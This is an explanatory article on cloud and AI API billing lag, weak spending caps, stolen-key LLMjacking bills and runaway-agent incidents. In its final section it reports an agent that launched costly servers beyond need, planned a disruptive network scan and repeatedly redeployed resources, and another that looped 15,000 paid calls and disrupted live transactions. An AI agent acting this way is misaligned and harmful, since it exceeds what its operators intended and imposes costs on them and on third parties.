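# Postpaid cloud and API billing without hard spending caps

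## How cloud usage becomes a bill, and why a budget is usually only an alert

Cloud providers rent out servers, storage, databases and, increasingly, access to AI models over the internet. Customers reach many of these services through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Most providers offer postpaid billing, or billing in arrears, in which customers use the service first and pay at the end of the month or when the debt reaches some threshold. Customers can set a monthly budget, but for years a budget at the largest providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, usually only sent a message when spending passed it, while the servers kept running and adding charges.

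Many organizations now give cloud accounts to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Some also give the agent a payment card with its own spending limit. Whether that limit covers everything the agent can spend depends on how a request becomes a charge and how long that takes.

### From a request to a payment

Suppose a company's app sends a question to Gemini, Google's AI model. The request includes an API key, a string of characters tied to one of the company's projects. The service answers if the key is valid, no matter who sent the request. On an ordinary postpaid account, nothing checks the cost against a budget at this point.

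A meter in the service counts what the request used. Language model usage is measured in tokens, the word fragments the model reads or writes, while server usage is measured in time and storage by the amount held. Each service then sends its usage records to a central billing system on its own schedule. Google Cloud products report at varying intervals, according to *Analyze billing data and cost trends with Reports*, and Azure customers may see data for some services sooner than for others, according to Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data*.

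The billing system then multiplies each quantity by the list price, or by a price from the customer's contract, and subtracts any discounts and credits. The result is charged to a billing account, which, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing overview*, determines who pays for a given set of resources. Resources belong to projects, and one billing account can pay for many projects, including projects in a different organization. The billing account is linked to a card or bank account. An engineer or agent working in a project can create charges without seeing those payment details.

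Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle* describes several ways customers pay. Large customers typically get a monthly invoice by the fifth business day of the following month and pay it by check or bank transfer. On 30-day terms, a request made on the first of a month can go unpaid for about nine weeks. Smaller customers sign up online, and Google automatically charges their card or bank account, either once a month or whenever the balance reaches a threshold.

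When costs reach the threshold, Google charges the card but keeps the service running, so the threshold doesn't limit spending. Google sets the threshold, which might start at $100 for a new account. If the account is in good standing, Google raises the threshold after it is reached, and may do so several times. Google can charge the card repeatedly in one month, and a single charge can exceed the threshold if costs build up quickly.

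With prepaid credit, the customer pays before use, each request draws down the balance, and the provider refuses further requests when the credit runs out. Google uses this model for some customers of the Gemini API in AI Studio, its website for developers, with a minimum purchase of $10. Deductions can come late, so a balance can fall below zero; Google then pauses the service and takes the shortfall out of the next purchase. To avoid such pauses, Google recommends auto-reload, a setting that can, for example, buy another $50 of credit each time the balance drops below $10. With auto-reload on, spending no longer stops when the original credit runs out.

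### Alerts, caps, quotas and cards

A budget alert is a message that the provider sends when recorded or forecast spending passes a set amount. By default, Google sends one at 50%, 90% and 100% of the budget. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Azure budgets says that when a threshold is passed, "Resources aren't affected, and your consumption isn't stopped." Forecast alerts should give earlier warning, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast, so new accounts don't get them. AWS also sends an alert on actual spending only once per budget period for each threshold, so someone who misses the email doesn't get another.

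A hard cap is a limit at which the provider refuses further use or stops resources. Prepaid credit without auto-reload is close to a hard cap. Google Cloud and AWS introduced enforced limits for postpaid accounts in 2026, with different rules about what they stop.

Quotas and rate limits cap how much of a resource a customer may use, or how fast, such as requests per minute, tokens per minute, or servers per region. The service can apply them as it admits a request because it can count requests without pricing them. But they don't limit spending, and a modest number of units can still cost a lot. Good Tech Things' *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer*, an essay by a writer who then worked at Google Cloud, describes a small program that edits each uploaded file and saves it back. Saving counts as an upload, so the program keeps triggering itself. The essay estimates that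 this could cost five figures overnight, even with a limit of one copy running at a time.

Card limits apply at a different point, when a merchant tries to charge the card. A virtual card is a card number issued by software, with its own spending limit and rules. The merchant asks the card issuer to approve the amount, a request called card authorization, and the issuer can decline if the charge would exceed the limit. A postpaid cloud provider doesn't request authorization for each prompt or hour of server time. It charges the card later, after the customer has used the resources and owes the money, so what a card limit covers depends on whose card is on the billing account.

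### How late the cost data arrives

Billing lag is the time between using a resource and its cost reaching the system that checks the budget. AWS and Microsoft publish figures for the timing of both cost data and budget checks. Google gives a range for the timing of cost data and, in Google Cloud's *Set up programmatic notifications*, a rough frequency for budget updates.

| Provider | When cost data arrives | How often the provider updates or checks budgets |
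|---|---|---|
| AWS | At least one refresh a day | Up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart |
| Google Cloud | Usually within a day, sometimes after more than 24 hours | Status messages to the customer's programs several times a day; email only when spending meets a threshold |
| Azure | Typically within 8–24 hours | Every 24 hours, with an email normally within an hour of the check |

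These waits can add up. On Azure, a cost that takes 24 hours to arrive and just misses the daily check waits another 24 hours, and the email may take one more hour, for a total of 49 hours. On Microsoft's support forum, a customer named Prasad complained that a budget still showed £99.78 a couple of days after real spending had passed £100, and the accepted answer was that budgets usually take 24 to 48 hours to catch up. AWS's frequent budget updates help less than they seem to, because AWS promises to refresh the underlying billing data just once a day. Its cost charts run to the end of the previous day, and AWS's *Exploring your data using Cost Explorer* warns that some figures take longer than 24 hours to arrive.

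According to Google's figures, charges on self-serve accounts can reach the payments account within 5 to 15 minutes of use, well before cost reports and budget alerts reflect them. A customer may therefore learn of a problem from the card statement before the budget email arrives.

These delays are normal, and faults lengthen them. In January 2026, Google told customers that cost data from January 10 onwards might be missing from the export many companies use to analyse their spending (Cerrato, *Google delays in Billing data export to BigQuery*, 2026). Google later gave January 18 as the date of the fix (Harness, *GCP Billing Delay*, 2026). The notice did not mention budget alerts, but any company that had built its own spending monitor on the export could have been up to eight days behind.

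The providers' activity logs update much faster than their billing data. In July 2026 InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* pointed out that CloudTrail, the AWS log of actions in an account, shows the launch of a server or a call to an AI model within minutes, while the cost appears about a day later. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work at AWS, argued in the article that the company should make billing at least "semi realtime". CloudTrail records the action but not its price, which a budget needs.

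### How far spending can run past a cap

These delays put a rough bound on overshoot, the amount a customer spends beyond a cap before the cap takes effect. Suppose actual spending reaches the cap at noon. With a billing lag of L hours, the cost data showing the breach reaches the system that checks the budget L hours after noon. Enforcement takes another E hours, which consists of the wait for the next check and the time the provider needs to block new requests. If the customer keeps spending at a burn rate of r per hour, the overshoot is r × (L + E).

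Some costs continue after the block. Requests that the service had already admitted may run to completion, at a cost Q. Persistent resources, which cost money for as long as they exist, may keep charging until someone deletes them or the provider stops them too; call that cost P. Together:

**overshoot ≈ r × (L + E) + Q + P**

Every term has a counterpart in the rules for Google's 2026 caps. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the customer pays any charges that accrue during the reporting delay, requests in progress finish and are billed, and existing servers and disks continue to incur charges.

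If a workload costs $30 an hour, nothing else is running, and enforcement is instant, a 10-minute lag produces an overshoot of $5 ($30 × 1/6), and a 24-hour lag produces one of $720 ($30 × 24). On a $100 cap, the customer would pay $105 with the 10-minute lag and $820 with the 24-hour lag.

The formula doesn't include the size of the cap, so a $100 cap and a $10,000 cap overshoot by the same amount if the burn rate and delays are the same. This makes small budgets the hardest to protect. Google advises customers to set a budget somewhat below what they can afford, to leave room for the delay. This works in the example if the lag is 10 minutes, since a $95 cap keeps spending within $100, but not if the lag is 24 hours, when even a $1 cap would let about $721 through.

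The formula also covers an alert if E includes the time a person takes to read the message and act. Say the $30-an-hour process passes its budget at 6 p.m. on Thursday, the email arrives 24 hours later, and somebody opens it at 9 a.m. on Monday, after another 63 hours. By then the process has run $2,610 over budget.

Spending rates are seldom steady, so for a safe bound, r has to be the highest rate the account can reach during the delay. A quota can limit that rate. If a rate limit allows a million tokens a minute and a million tokens cost $5, the account can spend at most $300 an hour on that model, or $7,200 over a one-day delay. The customer can then judge whether that amount is tolerable, whereas without a quota there may be no known maximum.

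### Why providers offered alerts only

Providers have explained why cost data is late and why they let services keep running after a customer exceeds a budget, but they have said less about why customers who want a hard cap can't have one.

Google attributes the delay to "the complexity of our billing and processing systems", and Microsoft attributes it to services reporting usage at different intervals. It is natural to infer that the lag also kept providers from offering caps, but the reasons they give explain only the lag itself. Fresher data also costs money. Snowflake, a data-storage company, lets customers have their budgets refreshed every hour, but its *Cost management* (2025) notes that the shorter interval raises the computing cost of the budget itself.

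Discounts add to the difficulty because the final price of an hour of computing may not be settled when the hour ends. Google gives a discount on some servers that run for much of the month, and other discounts depend on total spending over a longer period. According to Cloudaware's *Data Health & Freshness*, some AWS enterprise discounts arrive days or weeks after the month has closed. Azure can revise its charges until it issues the invoice. A budget that tracks what the customer will actually owe has to wait for these adjustments. Google's caps avoid the wait by using list prices and ignoring discounts, which Google says it does for speed. Google has not said that discounts held caps back before, so that remains an inference.

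Providers have been explicit about the harm of stopping a live business. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, tells customers that it does not turn services off at the budget by default, because a jump in cost might come from a bug or equally from an app suddenly becoming popular. AWS, in the instructions for its new spend limits, calls hitting one "a disruptive experience". *The Sky's the Limit*, an independent 2023 essay on AWS limits, makes the same case and adds that most businesses already struggle to understand their cloud spending and would struggle to choose the right figure. A provider can forgive a bill afterwards, but nobody can retroactively fix "our site went down", as a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued in November 2025.

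This is a good argument for making alerts the default, but a much weaker one against letting customers choose a cap, which is what the critics wanted. Good Tech Things asked for a button to shut down everything in a test account once it passed its monthly budget. The essay also noted that Azure already had a spending limit for certain free and promotional accounts, but customers lost that limit when they moved to ordinary pay-as-you-go.

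Customers who needed a hard spending limit had to build one themselves. Google publishes a script that disconnects a project from its billing account when a budget message reports overspending. This shuts down every service in the project, including free ones, and Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* warns that it still cannot guarantee spending within the budget, because the message arrives late. On AWS, a budget can trigger an action that stops a server, but if the server belongs to a group that scales automatically, the scaling system restarts or replaces it. By April 2026, two Google managers, McMullin and Gupta (2026), had acknowledged in *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era* that cost tools typically send alerts without enforcing limits, and that many enterprises had been forced into destructive workarounds such as removing the form of payment.

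Critics offer the remaining explanation, which is commercial. In September 2025 another commenter on Hacker News wrote that a spending limit "would probably hurt the business model" of AWS. A critic in Tech Monitor made the milder argument that AWS built its billing for companies that negotiate discounts over several years, rather than for people paying with personal credit cards. No provider has given lost revenue as a reason, and none would be likely to.

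The evidence that providers want to profit from accidental overspending is mixed. They often forgive runaway bills, though a Good Tech Things essay reports that four of the six senior developers consulted had at some point had to beg for this. Forgiveness is at the provider's discretion, and as long as the customer owes the excess by default, the provider has little financial reason to shorten the metering lag. The essay proposed a hard cap under which the provider would absorb any excess until it could shut the resources down. Google's caps leave the excess with the customer. For several services, they also rely on rough estimates based on list prices, and the detailed cost reports arrive as late as before. Slow and scattered metering explains why a cap could not be exact, but Google was able to introduce inexact caps without waiting for the metering to improve.

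## Stolen keys: the Gemini and Bedrock bills of 2026

A three-person software company in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month on Gemini. On February 11 and 12, 2026, someone used the company's API key to generate text and images with Gemini 3 Pro, running up $82,314.44 in charges. One of the developers posted about the bill on Reddit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, the company faced bankruptcy if Google insisted on payment.

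The thief spent an average of about $1,715 an hour ($82,314.44 over 48 hours), nearly 7,000 times the company's usual 25 cents an hour. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports a roughly 455-fold increase, but that figure compares two days of theft with a month of normal use.

The thief spent an average of $1,715 an hour. At that rate, a hard cap that took effect 10 minutes late would have allowed about $286 of extra spending, and one that took effect 24 hours late would have allowed about $41,157. With a $300 monthly cap, the company would have owed about $586 or $41,457, respectively. The thief's peak rate was probably higher than the average, so the overshoot could have been larger. Google now offers project caps on the Gemini API with a delay of about 10 minutes, and holds customers responsible for charges during the delay, according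 to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*.

The developers deleted the key, turned off the Gemini API and opened a support case. They argued that Google should freeze a service for review when usage jumps this far. Such a freeze could, like a quota, work from request counts instead of billing data.

Nobody has publicly established how the thief got the key. Some commenters suggested it had ended up in a public code repository, though the developers deny knowingly exposing it. Others suspected it was a type of key that Google had once told customers they could publish.

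### Public keys that became Gemini credentials

A website that shows a Google map sends an API key with each map request. The key sits in the page's code, where any visitor can read it. For years this was harmless by design, since Google used the key mainly to identify which project to bill. Google's instructions for Maps had developers paste the key into the page.

In February 2026 the security company Truffle Security reported that many of these public keys also worked for Gemini. Leon explained how in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. A developer creates a key for Maps and puts it on a public page. Perhaps three years later, a colleague turns on the Gemini API in the same project for a prototype. Unless someone has restricted the key to particular services, it now works for Gemini too. Google sent no warning, and new keys were unrestricted by default.

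A thief could copy a key from a web page and test it on Gemini with a single request. If the key worked, the thief could run up charges, use up the owner's quota, or read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini.

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working Google keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

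The scan counted vulnerable keys, not thefts, so it can't show how many of the year's large bills came from this flaw. Google puts more of the blame on customers. In *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, a story for the technology news site The Register, Johnson (2026) reports Google saying that the vast majority of these incidents come from compromised credentials, such as keys that customers accidentally leave in public code repositories.

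Some customers' accounts closely match the flaw. Rod Danan, who runs the job-search company Prentus, told The Register that the company had published its Maps key because Google's guidance said to. Prentus's Google bill had never passed $50 a month. In March 2026 Danan got an email about a $3,000 charge. Five minutes later, while he was looking for the cause, there was another charge for $5,000. By the time he shut down the API, Google had charged the card $10,138, almost entirely for AI-generated video and images, which Prentus had never used.

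A customer in Brazil gave a similar account on Google's developer forum, in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. The customer runs a family tire shop's website, which usually cost $44 a month, and created an unrestricted Maps key for it in 2021. In late 2025, the customer used AI Studio to build a small internal app and agreed to turn on the Gemini API. On June 10, 2026, Google charged the shop's card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending.

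In November 2025, Google told Truffle Security that the keys were working as intended. A week later, after seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified Truffle's report as a bug, and in December it began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini.

Google introduced a broader fix in stages, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). It started blocking dormant keys on May 7, 2026, and required developers to choose at least one permitted service when creating a key in its cloud console. On June 19, nine days after the charges to the tire shop, the Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted keys. Google planned to stop accepting any standard keys for Gemini by September. Their replacements, called auth keys, work only with Gemini by default and belong to an account created for a program rather than a person.

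The early stages of the fix may have missed some keys. In another forum post, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer describes a bill of more than $19,000 on a Maps key from 2018, in a project that never went live. Judging by the customer's dates, this happened around mid-June, at least a month after Google began blocking dormant keys. It isn't clear why this key still worked.

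The new rules stop a Maps key from silently becoming a Gemini credential. They do less for a developer who loses a key that was meant for Gemini. Google says it will quickly block auth keys that it finds leaked, but until it does, whoever holds the key can run up charges on the owner's account.

### A spending ceiling that rose during the attack

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, received a bill for A$25,672.86 in April 2026, although he had set a budget of A$10. Months earlier, he had published an app from AI Studio, and it was still running on Cloud Run, Google's service for hosting apps. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* quotes his explanation that the attacker found the app's public address and sent requests to it, and Google's own software added the Gemini key to each one. By his account, the attacker never obtained the key.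 The attacker sent more than 60,000 requests.

Davies had taken more precautions than many customers. He used a separate key for each project, separate billing accounts and two-factor authentication. He later counted nine Google Cloud safety features that could have prevented the bill, all of them off by default.

He saw the budget alert the next morning. By then Google had charged about A$10,000 to his card, which had run out of money. The empty card did not limit the bill, and another A$15,000 in charges came through while he was talking to Google support.

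Google did enforce a spending limit on the account. It sorts Gemini customers into tiers with different limits, and Davies's was $2,000. But it automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they spend more. When the attack took the account past $1,000, Google moved it to a tier with a limit between $20,000 and $100,000, without notifying him.

A ceiling that rises with spending protects poorly against theft because the thief's own spending helps to raise it. With a fixed ceiling of $2,000, Davies could have lost at most $2,000 plus the overshoot. If the first $1,000 of spending raises the ceiling to $20,000, the possible loss is about ten times as large. At the rate of spending in the Mexican case, an attacker would reach that first $1,000 in 35 minutes.

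Long-standing customers may be the most exposed. According to Johnson, Google could raise a $250 limit to $100,000 once an account was more than a month old and had spent $1,000 over its lifetime. A business that pays $50 a month reaches $1,000 in 20 months, so its limit could already be 2,000 times its normal monthly spending when a key is stolen.

The rule makes more sense as a way for Google to manage its own risk. A customer with a record of paying is less likely to default, and automatic increases keep a fast-growing app online. Google told The Register that it would keep the automatic increases. But a good payment record doesn't show who is sending today's requests. A ceiling guards against theft only if it stays where the customer set it until the customer agrees to a change, and if the key that runs up the charges isn't enough to make that change.

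### The $14,000 day on Amazon Bedrock

AWS sells access to AI models through Amazon Bedrock. In July 2026 InfoQ described a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and then was charged $14,000 in a single day. Attackers had stolen access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot. It planned to use Haiku, one of the cheaper versions of Claude, and expected to pay less than $100. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who made the case public, pointed to two settings that increased the damage. The keys gave full access to Bedrock rather than just to Haiku, and all the models were available from the start because in 2025 AWS had removed the step in which customers switched on the ones they wanted.

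The agency also used static keys, which keep working until someone revokes them. For more than a decade AWS has offered roles, which give a server temporary credentials instead. Attackers who break into the server can steal those too, but have less time to use them because they expire.

Spread over 24 hours, $14,000 is about $583 an hour, a third of the rate in the Mexican case. Even so, a budget would probably not have helped, because the whole attack was shorter than AWS's billing lag. A rule restricting the keys to Haiku would have applied to each request as it came in. The attackers could still have used Haiku, but each token would have cost the agency less.

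AWS restricts keys that it finds exposed online. When a key belonging to the security company Permiso was exposed in 2024, AWS sent several warnings and limited what the key could do, but attackers could still use it for Bedrock (Krebs on Security, 2024). AWS then extended the restrictions to Bedrock. They help if a key turns up in a public code repository, but much less if attackers take it from a private server and keep it to themselves, as they did with the agency's key.

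### Why stolen model access sells so quickly

Thieves have stolen cloud accounts for years, often to mine cryptocurrency. To do that, they have to launch servers, install mining software and avoid detection for days while the machines slowly earn coins. A stolen model key gives access to a model that the provider already runs, so the thief can sell its answers as soon as the key is active, with what InfoQ calls "no lag between theft and monetization".

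The buyers are often ordinary developers who want cheap access to expensive models, or people in places where the provider doesn't sell access. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the businesses that serve these buyers "transfer stations". Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao.

A buyer purchases credits from the transfer station and sends requests to its server. Software on the server attaches a real API key from the operator's collection, forwards the request to the AI provider and returns the answer. The same software handles customer billing and switches between keys, so the operator can stay in business after losing one. Much of this software is open source, so new operators don't have to write their own.

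Operators need a steady supply of keys that cost less than the list price, and many use stolen ones. Thieves find keys in badly secured files and code repositories, trick developers into giving up their passwords, or hide malicious code in software packages developers download. In cases Unit 42 investigated, attackers connected exposed keys to a transfer station within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims discovered and stopped the theft.

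Resale may also explain why the charges build up so quickly. One person would struggle to use $1,700 of Gemini an hour, but a transfer station can have many customers. No public evidence links the Mexican company's key to a transfer station, though.

The operator also has little reason to limit usage. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes Jet Night, a service that Google believes runs on stolen keys and that sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. An operator who paid for tokens would lose money on heavy users at that price. With stolen keys, an extra request costs the operator almost nothing, and the victim owes the full list price.

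In November 2026 Google's security teams published *The Rise of LLMJacking*, a study of this trade based partly on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some victims had more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in one day, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). They included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. At $100,000 a day, even a cap with a 10-minute delay would let through nearly $700. Some businesses lost up to $1m, according to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026).

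Some sellers look for unprotected AI servers instead of keys. Pillar Security set up decoy servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes the supply chain that Pillar found behind the attacks. One part scanned the internet for open AI services, another tested whether they worked, and a marketplace called silver.inc resold access to more than 30 model providers at a discount.

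These figures are better evidence of how bad a theft can get than of how often it happens, because companies call in investigators for their worst incidents. Google and Palo Alto Networks also both sell products meant to prevent such incidents. Still, the separate investigations each found that resale is an established business, and their findings on speed match the victims' reports.

Unit 42 also warns that attackers who take over a developer's account, and not just one key, can create more keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. A spending cap therefore offers little protection if the stolen account has permission to remove it.

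### Who paid

Google's starting position is that customers are responsible for protecting their keys. In the Mexican case, its representative cited Google's Shared Responsibility Model, under which Google looks after the infrastructure and customers secure their credentials and guard against misuse. Results have varied in practice.

| Customer | Charges | Last reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican software company | $82,314.44 | No reduction as of March 5, 2026 |
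| Jesse Davies | A$25,672.86 | Google waived the bill |
| Prentus | $10,138 | Google refused a refund, then paid one after press coverage |
| Owner of the 2018 Maps key | $19,522.33 | Google approved a credit in August 2026 but had not processed it by September 10 |
| Brazilian tire shop | $14,000 | $7,500 charged and $6,500 pending when the customer posted |
| Agency using Amazon Bedrock | $14,000 | None reported |

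Davies also got back the A$9,800 that Google had collected in five payments, according to his statement in Mein-MMO's *He went to sleep normally*. It took him several days to reach a person at Google support.

Google initially refused to refund Prentus, telling Danan that it had found no evidence of fraud. After The Register published its story on May 13, Google reimbursed both Danan and Isuru Fonseka, the other customer named in the story. The timing suggests that publicity helped, though Google may already have been reviewing the cases.

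The owner of the 2018 key had bought Google Cloud through a reseller. According to the customer, Google took about $19,000 from the reseller's credit line while the dispute was still open, and the reseller then pressed the customer to accept a payment plan. Google approved a credit for the full amount on August 24, more than two months after the theft.

Another customer in the same forum thread reported £14,500 of Gemini charges in a day, of which Google had collected £8,500. The customer froze the card and asked the bank to reverse the payments, which it partly did. Google kept trying to collect the rest, including six times in one day. Blocking a card stops payments, but the provider can still treat the amount as owed.

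Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse to recover their money. The waivers show that recovery is possible, but customers can't count on it, and a small company may have to come up with the money while it waits for a decision. The known outcomes are also a skewed sample, because most come from customers who went to the press or posted publicly. Other customers may have paid their bills, or had Google waive them, without publicity.

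The responsibility argument is stronger in some cases than in others. A company that leaves a secret key in public code has failed to keep it secret, which only the company could do. Danan's company, by his account, followed Google's instructions, and Google later changed which paid services the key could be used for. Davies's case falls in between, because he published the app himself but Google's software supplied the key for every request.

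Providers can also agree in advance to cover such losses. In June 2023 Google offered to reimburse customers for up to $1 million in costs from crypto-mining attacks (Weiss, 2023, *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*). That offer was for mining, but Google has handled the Gemini bills case by case.

The published accounts of these cases mention no lawsuits, and so no court ruling on whether a customer must pay when a Google Maps key starts working for Gemini without warning. The Mexican developers reported the theft to the FBI, but an investigation would not by itself cancel the bill, even if it identified the thief.

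## Agents that overspend with no attacker: the DN42 scan and the accounting loop

On May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a computer network that volunteers run as a hobby. Its operator, known only by the username JertLinc, had given it full access to an AWS account and asked it to build an index of the network. About a day later, JertLinc shut the agent down and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30, with no stolen key involved.

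Nearly everything public about the case comes from *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a blog post by a network engineer who takes part in DN42. The post reproduces the agent's messages and the members' chat logs.

### A day on DN42

DN42's members link their machines over private connections to practise running a network with the routing technology internet providers use. To join, a newcomer follows a guide and submits a pull request, a proposed change to the network's shared registry. The agent instead opened a ticket asking an administrator to register it. It said that its instructions did not let it write code in shared repositories, and that it had only until its AWS key expired the following week. Members told it to read the guide and ask its owner for permission.

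The operator agreed, and the agent submitted a pull request later that day. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post from Programming guides for beginner that quotes the exchange at length, describes the agent's plan to scan a huge block of addresses every hour, sending up to 100 gigabits of traffic per second. Many members had connections of 0.1 to 1 gigabit per second.

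DN42 doesn't forbid scans. According to Lan Tian, members who run scans usually announce them on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep the traffic at a reasonable rate. The agent wrote that its data gathering would be "unobtrusive".

The agent had also launched the equipment. InfoQ lists five m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, plus load balancers (which spread traffic across servers) and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand). It reminded the members several times that the servers were already running and "consuming credits with each passing hour".

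Once DN42 members had seen the plan, some of them tried to waste the agent's tokens and its operator's money. They asked it to calculate how long the scan would take, and one sent it to a page of computer-generated nonsense, which it recognized as random words. The agent also built a website rating members by "Network Color and Happiness Level". Part of Lan Tian's post is about wasting the agent's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for. No thief was involved, but these members did try to increase the bill, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they added.

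After about 24 hours the operator stopped the agent, writing that the cost was "too high" and that there were "much charges on card". The operator asked the members to approve the pull request anyway and promised to start a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key. About an hour later, the DN42 mailing list received an email with the size of the bill and a request for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The members refused.

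The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894, and explained that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same template in CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates a set of resources from one file. Each deployment created another set of servers, load balancers and functions.

The bill, the reduction and the explanation all come from the operator's own account. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, notes that outsiders can't check the main records because the original ticket requires a login and the donation email is missing from the mailing list's public archive. The operator had asked for money, which gave them a motive to exaggerate, and one member had suspected a scam from the start. But someone who had invented the bill to collect donations would have had little reason to say later that AWS had cut it by 71%.

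Sources also disagree about the card charges that alerted the operator. InfoQ describes a single charge of $6,531.30, while Kelly, following Lan Tian, describes several, which fits the operator's own message better. It isn't known whether the operator had set up a budget alert, so the case isn't evidence that one failed.

### Four errors and one cap

Several things went wrong on DN42, and a spending cap would have helped with only some of them.

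The agent badly misjudged the job. No budget would have paid for the hourly scan it proposed of the address block fd00::/8. Addresses in that block share their first 8 bits, and the remaining 120 can vary, so the block contains 2^120 addresses, or about 10^36. A member estimated that scanning one ordinary subnet of 2^64 addresses at 100 gigabits per second would take on the order of a thousand years, and the block contains 2^56 such subnets, about 72 quadrillion.

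A useful index needs only the addresses that members use, and InfoQ reports community estimates that a $5-a-month server could have handled the work. The agent also launched its servers before they had joined the network they were meant to scan. Members still hadn't approved its registration when the operator shut the agent down.

The repeated deployments probably cost much more than the original misjudgment. AWS's list price for an m8g.12xlarge in its Virginia region is about $2.15 an hour, so five of them cost about $260 a day. Regional price differences are far too small to explain the gap between $260 and $6,531. One DN42 member mentioned 30 servers, which would cost about $1,550 a day. The rest could have come from more copies, load balancers, functions or outgoing traffic, but no itemized bill is public.

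The operator's permissions allowed all of this. The agent asked before writing code because it was instructed to, but apparently nothing required it to ask before renting servers. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, whereas AWS enforces a key's permissions whatever the agent decides. The key's expiry date was no protection, since a week at the average rate of $272 an hour would have cost about $45,700, and servers keep running after the key that launched them expires.

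Finally, the operator noticed late. This made each of the other errors more expensive, because the servers were persistent resources and kept adding charges.

A hard cap could have limited the cost of the agent's wrong estimate and broad permissions if it was low enough and took effect quickly, though it would not have corrected either one. The original five servers would have used up a $50 cap in under five hours. A $300 cap would have covered those servers for a full day but left almost nothing for copies, and a cap above $6,531 would have had no effect.

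An AWS budget can trigger a rule that forbids new resources, which would have prevented further copies but left the existing ones running. To limit the bill, a cap also has to shut down running servers, as AWS's newer spend limits can. Since the agent had full access to the account, the cap would also have needed protection from the agent.

### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

A second case, from September 2026, involved a much larger organization. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes it in a report mostly about attackers who use AI or target it, although this case had no attacker. Pogorelec (2026) based the headline of a news story on it, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) draws on that story and gives the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

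A global financial-services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The agent found a corrupted null value, a damaged field that should have been marked as empty, and called a tool to format the record. When the tool failed, the agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt led to more paid requests. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 API calls and ran up about $50,000 in charges.

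If the calls account for the whole bill, they cost at most $3.33 each on average ($50,000 / 15,000). Churchill calls them "high-cost" but doesn't identify the API. At $5 per million tokens, $3.33 would buy about 667,000 tokens, so the calls were either very large requests to a model or requests to another expensive service.

The loop lasted less than an hour, so the agent spent at least $833 a minute on average, about 29 times the rate of the thief who used the Mexican company's Gemini key. At that rate, a cap that took effect 10 minutes late would have let through at least $8,333. A cap delayed by 24 hours would have stopped none of the spending, because the loop would already have ended.

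The table shows roughly what each operator would have owed under different caps. It assumes that spending was steady, over 24 hours for DN42 and one hour for the accounting agent, and that reaching the cap stops everything, including servers already running.

| Hard cap | DN42, 10-minute delay | DN42, 24-hour delay | Accounting agent, 10-minute delay | Accounting agent, 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
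| $50 | $95 | $6,531 | $8,383 | $50,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,045 | $6,531 | $9,333 | $50,000 |
| $10,000 | $6,531 (cap not reached) | $6,531 (cap not reached) | $18,333 | $50,000 |

With a 10-minute delay, the DN42 operator's bill depends mostly on the cap the operator chooses. The accounting agent spent so fast that lowering its cap from $1,000 to $50 would have saved only $950 of a bill above $9,000.

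A large company also has trouble choosing a cap. A global financial firm may spend far more than $50,000 on cloud services in a normal month, so a company-wide cap could leave room for the entire loop. Even a cap on this agent alone would have limited only the spending. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and according to Churchill it also disrupted live transactions.

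Churchill recommends checking a budget and a call limit before each paid action, and stopping for a human when the agent can't resolve a tool failure. In Churchill's example, a limit halts the agent at the 200th call. At $3.33 a call, the bill would have been about $667. With a limit of three attempts per record, it might have been $10, assuming one call per attempt.

The software running the agent can enforce either limit without waiting for billing data, because it can count calls as it makes them. A limit on total calls is hard to set, since an agent with 15,000 records to check might properly make 15,000 calls, and a lower limit could stop useful work. Limiting failed attempts on the same record avoids this problem, because an agent that is making progress moves on to the next record.

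### Older loops, and how AWS detects them

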